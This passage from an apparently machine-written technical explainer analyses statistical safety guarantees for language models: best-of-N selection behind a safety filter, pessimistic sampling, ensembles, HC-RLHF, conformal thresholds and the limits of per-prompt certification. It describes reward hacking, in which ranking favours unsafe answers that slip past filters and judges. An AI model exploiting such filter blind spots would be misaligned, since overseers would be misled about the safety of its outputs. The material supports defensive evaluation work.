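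Suppose all sampled answers pass, but 1% of them are bad. A set of N samples contains at least one bad answer with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for N = 100. The probability that the system returns a bad answer depends on the proxy reward, and the table gives it under three assumptions.

| N | Bad answers outscore all good ones | 0.1% of samples are good and outscore the bad ones | Rewards of good and bad answers follow the same distribution |
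|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 57% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 0.7% | 1% |

In the last column every sample is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the risk stays at 1%. In the middle column, the system returns a bad answer if the samples include at least one bad answer and none of the rare good answers that score higher, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.989^N. This probability peaks at about 72% near N = 240, then falls as the rare good answers start to turn up. If every good answer outscored the bad ones, two samples would reduce the risk to 0.01%.

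Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n and some related methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. A developer can therefore search for the best n. Their search algorithm, HedgeTune, needs true rewards for a set of answers, so it depends on a trusted evaluation, as proxy points do.

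The main theorem of Wachi and colleagues extends the formula for the middle column to any distribution of rewards. For some reward level t, let A be the probability that one sample is good, passes and scores above t, and let B be the same probability for a bad sample. Then

probability of a bad result ≥ (1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N

because the system must return a bad answer if at least one bad sample scores above t and no good one does. Swapping the roles of good and bad gives an upper bound. The theorem assumes that the samples are independent and that the system filters them once, so it does not cover agents that revise an answer after seeing its score.

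As N grows, the probability of a bad result approaches 1 if the level t can rise with N so that NA goes to zero while NB goes to infinity. This can happen when the reward model's errors are normally distributed. An error with standard deviation σ exceeds c√(log N) with probability roughly N^(−c²/(2σ²)). If errors vary more on bad answers than on good ones, and true rewards are bounded, then for some c the expected number of good answers above c√(log N) goes to zero while the expected number of bad ones grows without limit.

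A quality check that is accurate on average can still let a bad answer through. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and a good answer otherwise. The check scores the good answer correctly but gives the bad one exactly the pass mark, and the reward model scores the bad one slightly higher than the good one. The check's root-mean-square error is then at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet 30,000 samples have a 95% chance of containing the bad answer, and the system returns it whenever it appears.

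### Tests of safety hacking

Wachi and colleagues first simulated the effect. In their simulation, 39% of samples were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe answers and 1.0 on the unsafe ones. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe results rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the standard deviation was 0.2 for both groups, unsafe results had disappeared by N = 32.

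They then sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful or adversarial prompts. An answer passed if the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 gave it at least a 95% probability of being safe. Safe RLHF's reward model ranked the answers that passed, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark stood in for true safety. The table shows the share of unsafe results, leaving out cases where no answer passed. The last two columns break down the figure for 256 samples by cause.

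| Filter and reward model | 1 sample | 256 samples | No safe answer passed | A safe answer passed but scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Safe RLHF | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Safe RLHF | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one safe answer passes, but it also gives the reward model more chances to rank an unsafe answer first. With Safe RLHF's reward model, the second effect was larger. With Skywork, another reward model, the same candidates and filter gave fewer unsafe results as N grew. One likely reason is that Safe RLHF's annotators judged helpfulness separately from harm, so its reward model can give detailed harmful advice a high score.

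The increase from 9.1% to 13.4% is much smaller than in the simulation. Most of the risk at 256 samples was already present with one sample, where it came from the filter alone. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the 9.1% may be safe answers that it misjudged. The experiment confirms that ranking can make a filter's errors worse, but it provides no evidence that an unsafe result becomes nearly certain at practical sample sizes.

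### Pessimistic selection

Wachi and colleagues propose a rule that restrains the reward's influence, called *constrained pessimistic sampling*:

1. Sample N answers and drop those that fail the check. If none is left, return a fixed fallback, such as declining to answer.
2. Clip the rewards of the remaining answers to a fixed range of width R.
3. Give each answer the weight max( 0, (r − λ)/β ), where r is its clipped reward and λ is the number that makes the weights average 1.
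4. Draw one answer with probability proportional to its weight.

These weights maximise the expected clipped reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from a uniform choice among the answers that passed. Here λ is again a Lagrange multiplier, for the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose four answers pass, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and β = 1. Then λ = 2/3, and the system returns them with probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%, whereas constrained best-of-N would always return the answer with reward 3.

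Let κ be the share of bad answers among all those the filter passes. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of a bad result is at most

κ + √( (R/β) κ(1 − κ) )

for every N. With κ = 1% and R/β = 1, this is 11%. Their proof also shows that no weight can exceed 1 + R/β, which leads directly to a simpler bound of (1 + R/β)κ, or 2% in this case. Whenever the simpler bound is below 100%, it is also the tighter of the two. The fallback matters for both, because a system that had to answer even when nothing passed could return an answer that the filter had rejected.

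In the simulation, pessimistic sampling with β = 1 kept unsafe results between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, with an average true reward of about 0.79. With β = 0.02, 15% of results were unsafe at N = 8,192, because the rule approaches constrained best-of-N as β shrinks.

The rule limits how far selection can multiply the filter's errors, but it cannot identify the bad answers among those that pass. It can also be less safe than constrained best-of-N. With the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, the rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, and the rule made less use of that ranking.

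### Safety margins and ensembles

Raising the pass mark works well against small random errors. Suppose the quality score equals true quality plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the pass mark starts at the floor of 0.55. An answer with a true quality of 0.3 passes 0.62% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 0.65 reduces this to 0.02%, but it also reduces the pass rate for an answer with a true quality of 0.7 from 93% to 69%.

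A margin does not help when the score is systematically wrong. The well-written but false answer in the previous section scored 0.7, the same as the accurate plain answer, so any pass mark that excluded one would exclude both. Wachi and colleagues' experiment suggests such errors are common enough to matter. Their pass mark of 0.95 was already strict, but of the single answers that passed, HarmBench's classifier still rated 9.1% unsafe.

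An ensemble requires an answer to pass several filters, and it helps less when their errors overlap. Suppose 10% of sampled answers are bad and each filter passes a tenth of the bad ones. With one filter, 1% of samples are bad but pass, so 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one such answer. Adding a second filter with independent errors reduces the rate to 0.1% and the chance to 9.5%. If half the bad answers that pass the first filter also pass the second, the chance is 39%. Even with independent errors, the chance returns to 63% for 1,000 samples.

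Filters trained on similar data probably miss many of the same bad answers. Wachi and colleagues tested Llama Guard and ShieldGemma separately, so their results do not measure how much combining the two would help. Before relying on an ensemble, a developer should measure how often one filter catches bad answers that the other misses. The test should use answers that rank highly on the proxy reward, since those are the most likely to be selected.

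### Certifying an average

A margin can also allow for sampling error, which arises because a developer tests a model on a limited number of prompts. For averages, statisticians can bound this error without assuming anything about the distribution of prompts, except that the test prompts and the future ones come independently from the same source. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a test on n fresh prompts overstates the true average by more than

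√( log(1/δ)/(2n) )

with probability at most δ. For 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.039 with 1,000 prompts and 0.012 with 10,000.

This covers a model that the developer chose without looking at the test prompts. Learning theory requires more, because training picks a model from a vast number of candidates, some of which do well on the training data by luck. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) defines the goal for problems with limits. For any distribution of data, a method given enough samples must find, with high probability, a model that is nearly optimal and nearly meets its limits. The usual definition covers only the objective, so a model could satisfy it and still break a limit. The paper argues that constrained problems are no harder to learn in this sense than unconstrained ones.

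The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, HC-RLHF, turns such a bound into a test that a model can fail. It splits the prompts into two sets and trains on one of them with a pessimistic limit:

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ threshold

where K depends on the confidence level and the number of samples. The team makes this margin larger than a single statistical test would need, because training evaluates the model on the same prompts many times and so makes it look safer than it is. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

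For example, suppose the limit on average cost is zero and the costs of the answers to 400 held-out prompts have a standard deviation of 3. The 95% upper bound is then the sample mean plus 0.25, so a model with a mean of −0.3 passes, while one with a mean of −0.2 fails even though its measured average meets the limit. If the sample mean is close to normally distributed, the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 5%. This guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps training new models until one passes on the same held-out prompts. If 20 models each have an independent 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

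The team trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and reported that HC-RLHF was safe with high probability and improved on earlier methods in both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the guarantee covers only the learned cost, which is a serious restriction here because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that fixed the zero point in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't alone mean that the answers are safe.

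Tasks with known correct answers avoid this problem. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to combine a cheap language model with an expensive one. In each of up to four rounds, the cheap model reasons its way to an answer, and the expensive one judges that answer and supplies its own. The policy can accept either answer or continue. The system keeps every action that the policy gives a probability of at least κ (here a threshold), so it may return several answers. The quality limit requires these to include the correct answer in at least 90% or 80% of cases, excluding questions that no sequence of actions would have solved.

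During training, the threshold moves a little after each question. With a 90% target, a miss should lower it nine times as far as a success raises it, so that it settles where one question in ten is a miss. (The printed update has the opposite sign, which would make the sets smaller after a miss.) After training, *conformal prediction* sets the final threshold using held-out questions. For each one, the developer finds the highest threshold at which the set still contains the correct answer. With 99 held-out questions and a 90% target, the final threshold is the tenth-lowest of these values. A new question's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the final threshold at most 10% of the time.

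This argument needs no assumption about how good the policy is. On two question-answering benchmarks, Si and colleagues reduced costs by up to 30% compared with other methods while meeting the target. As with HC-RLHF, the guarantee holds only on average over questions, so all the failures could be on one subject.

### Why no test can certify every prompt

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could still be wrong for every patient under 25. A patient would want a 95% chance of a correct range for someone with their own age, history and symptoms. Statisticians had already proved that a method can guarantee this for all distributions only if its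 ranges have infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero.

For a language model, the reason is roughly as follows.

1. Choose a prompt that makes up one in a million of those that users send. A test on 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of not including it.
2. Imagine two models that behave identically on all other prompts. On this one, the first always answers well and the second always answers badly.
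3. Unless the prompt appears in the test, both models produce the same test results, so any method based on those results must reach the same verdict on both.
4. If the method may wrongly certify the second model on this prompt at most 5% of the time, it can certify the first at most about 6% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to every other rare prompt, so a method that is seldom wrong about rare prompts can hardly ever certify one. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so each has a nonzero probability and the original theorem does not strictly apply, but the probabilities are so small that this makes little practical difference.

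The blood-pressure theorem concerns single outcomes, while a per-prompt limit concerns expected quality. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that researchers have proved similar results for the mean or median at a given input. One of these results, from *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021), is that estimating the median at an input without assumptions is fundamentally as hard as predicting a new outcome there. Averaging over single answers therefore does not remove the difficulty.

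Assuming that quality changes smoothly from one input to the next can remove this problem, because tests on nearby inputs are then informative about an unseen one. This assumption is plausible for blood pressure and age, but less so for language, where changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

A developer can also test a particular prompt directly. If the model fails on it at least 1% of the time, the probability that n independent answers are all good is at most 0.99^n. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 good answers with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one answer is bad, the developer needs 473 in total to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no failures.

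Testing 10,000 prompts with 300 answers each requires three million answers. Even then, 5% of the prompts with a failure rate just above 1% would pass by chance. To be 95% confident that none of the 10,000 verdicts is wrong, the developer needs about 1,215 answers without a failure for each prompt, or 12 million in total. People cannot read that many, so a learned judge would have to grade most of them, and the certificate would apply only to that judge's score. Any further training of the model would also invalidate the results.

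### Limits on almost every input

Boero and colleagues study training with a limit on every input, and their guarantees are compatible with this impossibility because they allow a small share of failures. Under several assumptions, they prove that a model that meets the limit on all its training examples will, with high probability, also meet it on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new ones. The theorem doesn't identify the inputs in the remaining fraction ε.

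The reason is similar to the calculation for a single prompt. A fixed model that breaks the limit on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of meeting it on 300 random examples. Training chooses among many models, so there must be enough examples to make a lucky pass by any of them unlikely. With a million possible models, about 1,700 examples would keep the chance of any such pass below 5%. Counting models doesn't work for a neural network, so Boero and colleagues instead assume *uniform convergence*, meaning that training averages approach the true averages for all models in the class at once. This assumption does not give the rate of convergence, which the size of ε for a given language model depends on.

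Meeting the limits is only half of the goal, because the model should also have nearly the best possible objective. For convex problems, the difference from the optimum is at most

3ζ₀ + γζ

where ζ₀ and ζ are the largest differences between training and true averages for the objective and the constrained loss, and γ is the largest value of the optimal multiplier. Both differences shrink as the data grows, but a huge γ can make the bound useless. The largest multipliers tend to belong to rare inputs, which the training data is most likely to miss.

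The example of finding the number θ closest to 1 that does not exceed any value of x, where x lies between 0 and 1, shows how slow learning can be without a bound on the multiplier. If x is uniformly distributed, the error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. If values near zero are extremely rare, the error falls only in proportion to 1/log N, so halving the error obtained with 1,000 samples would take about a million. Some other distributions make learning even slower. Clipping the multipliers restores a bound, but that bound applies to the problem with loosened limits.

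For neural networks, the losses must also be strongly convex or convex in the model's output and must not change too abruptly, and the network must be able to closely imitate any mixture of networks on almost every input. The bound then gains a term for the duality gap, which more data does not reduce. For training with multipliers, Boero and colleagues prove only that at least one of the models that minimise the Lagrangian has the promised properties, and training might find a different one.

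In the experiment on predicting whether a team of AI agents would solve a programming task, the method without clipping kept the loss below 1.5 on nearly all test examples, which means the classifier gave the correct label a probability of at least 22% on those examples. This limit is easier to check than a floor on a language model's expected quality, because each example has a recorded label and a single pass through the classifier gives the exact loss.

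### Guarantees for groups of prompts

Groups of prompts, such as medical questions or prompts in Swahili, are a middle ground between the average over all prompts and a single prompt. Barber and colleagues first consider a guarantee for every group above a certain size, including groups nobody has identified. A simple way to get this guarantee is to limit the failure rate over all prompts. If a model fails on at most 0.05% of all prompts, it fails on at most 5% of any group that makes up at least 1% of them, because even if every failure fell in that group, the rate there would be at most 0.05/1, or 5%. About 6,000 answers to random prompts, with no failures among them, would certify the 0.05% limit with 95% confidence.

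This simple approach requires the model to be almost perfect on average. For prediction ranges, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it must cover every possible group of that size. They obtain more useful results by restricting the groups in advance, for example to people similar to a given patient. They give a modified conformal method for such cases and show that the width of its ranges depends on the complexity of the permitted collection of groups.

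With a fixed list of groups, a developer can test each one separately. To be 95% confident that every one of 50 groups has a failure rate of at most 1%, the developer needs about 690 answers with no failures from each group, or 34,500 in total. This is feasible even if people check a large share of the answers. The developer can also give each group its own floor and multiplier in training.

The result is still weak evidence about individual prompts, because a model could fail every time on a prompt that makes up 1% of its group. The groups should therefore be based on the ways a model is likely to fail, such as types of harm, languages and styles of disguise, and not just on the dataset's subject headings. For a few prompts where failure would be especially serious, it is practical to sample 300 answers each.

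The judge's errors carry over into all these figures. If a judge detects at least half of all bad answers, a certified rate of 1% for detected failures means a true failure rate of at most 2%. But the developer has to measure the detection rate on the final system's own answers, because training and selection favour bad answers that the judge misses. In the extreme case, constrained best-of-N, every returned answer has already passed the filter, so testing with the same filter would find no failures.
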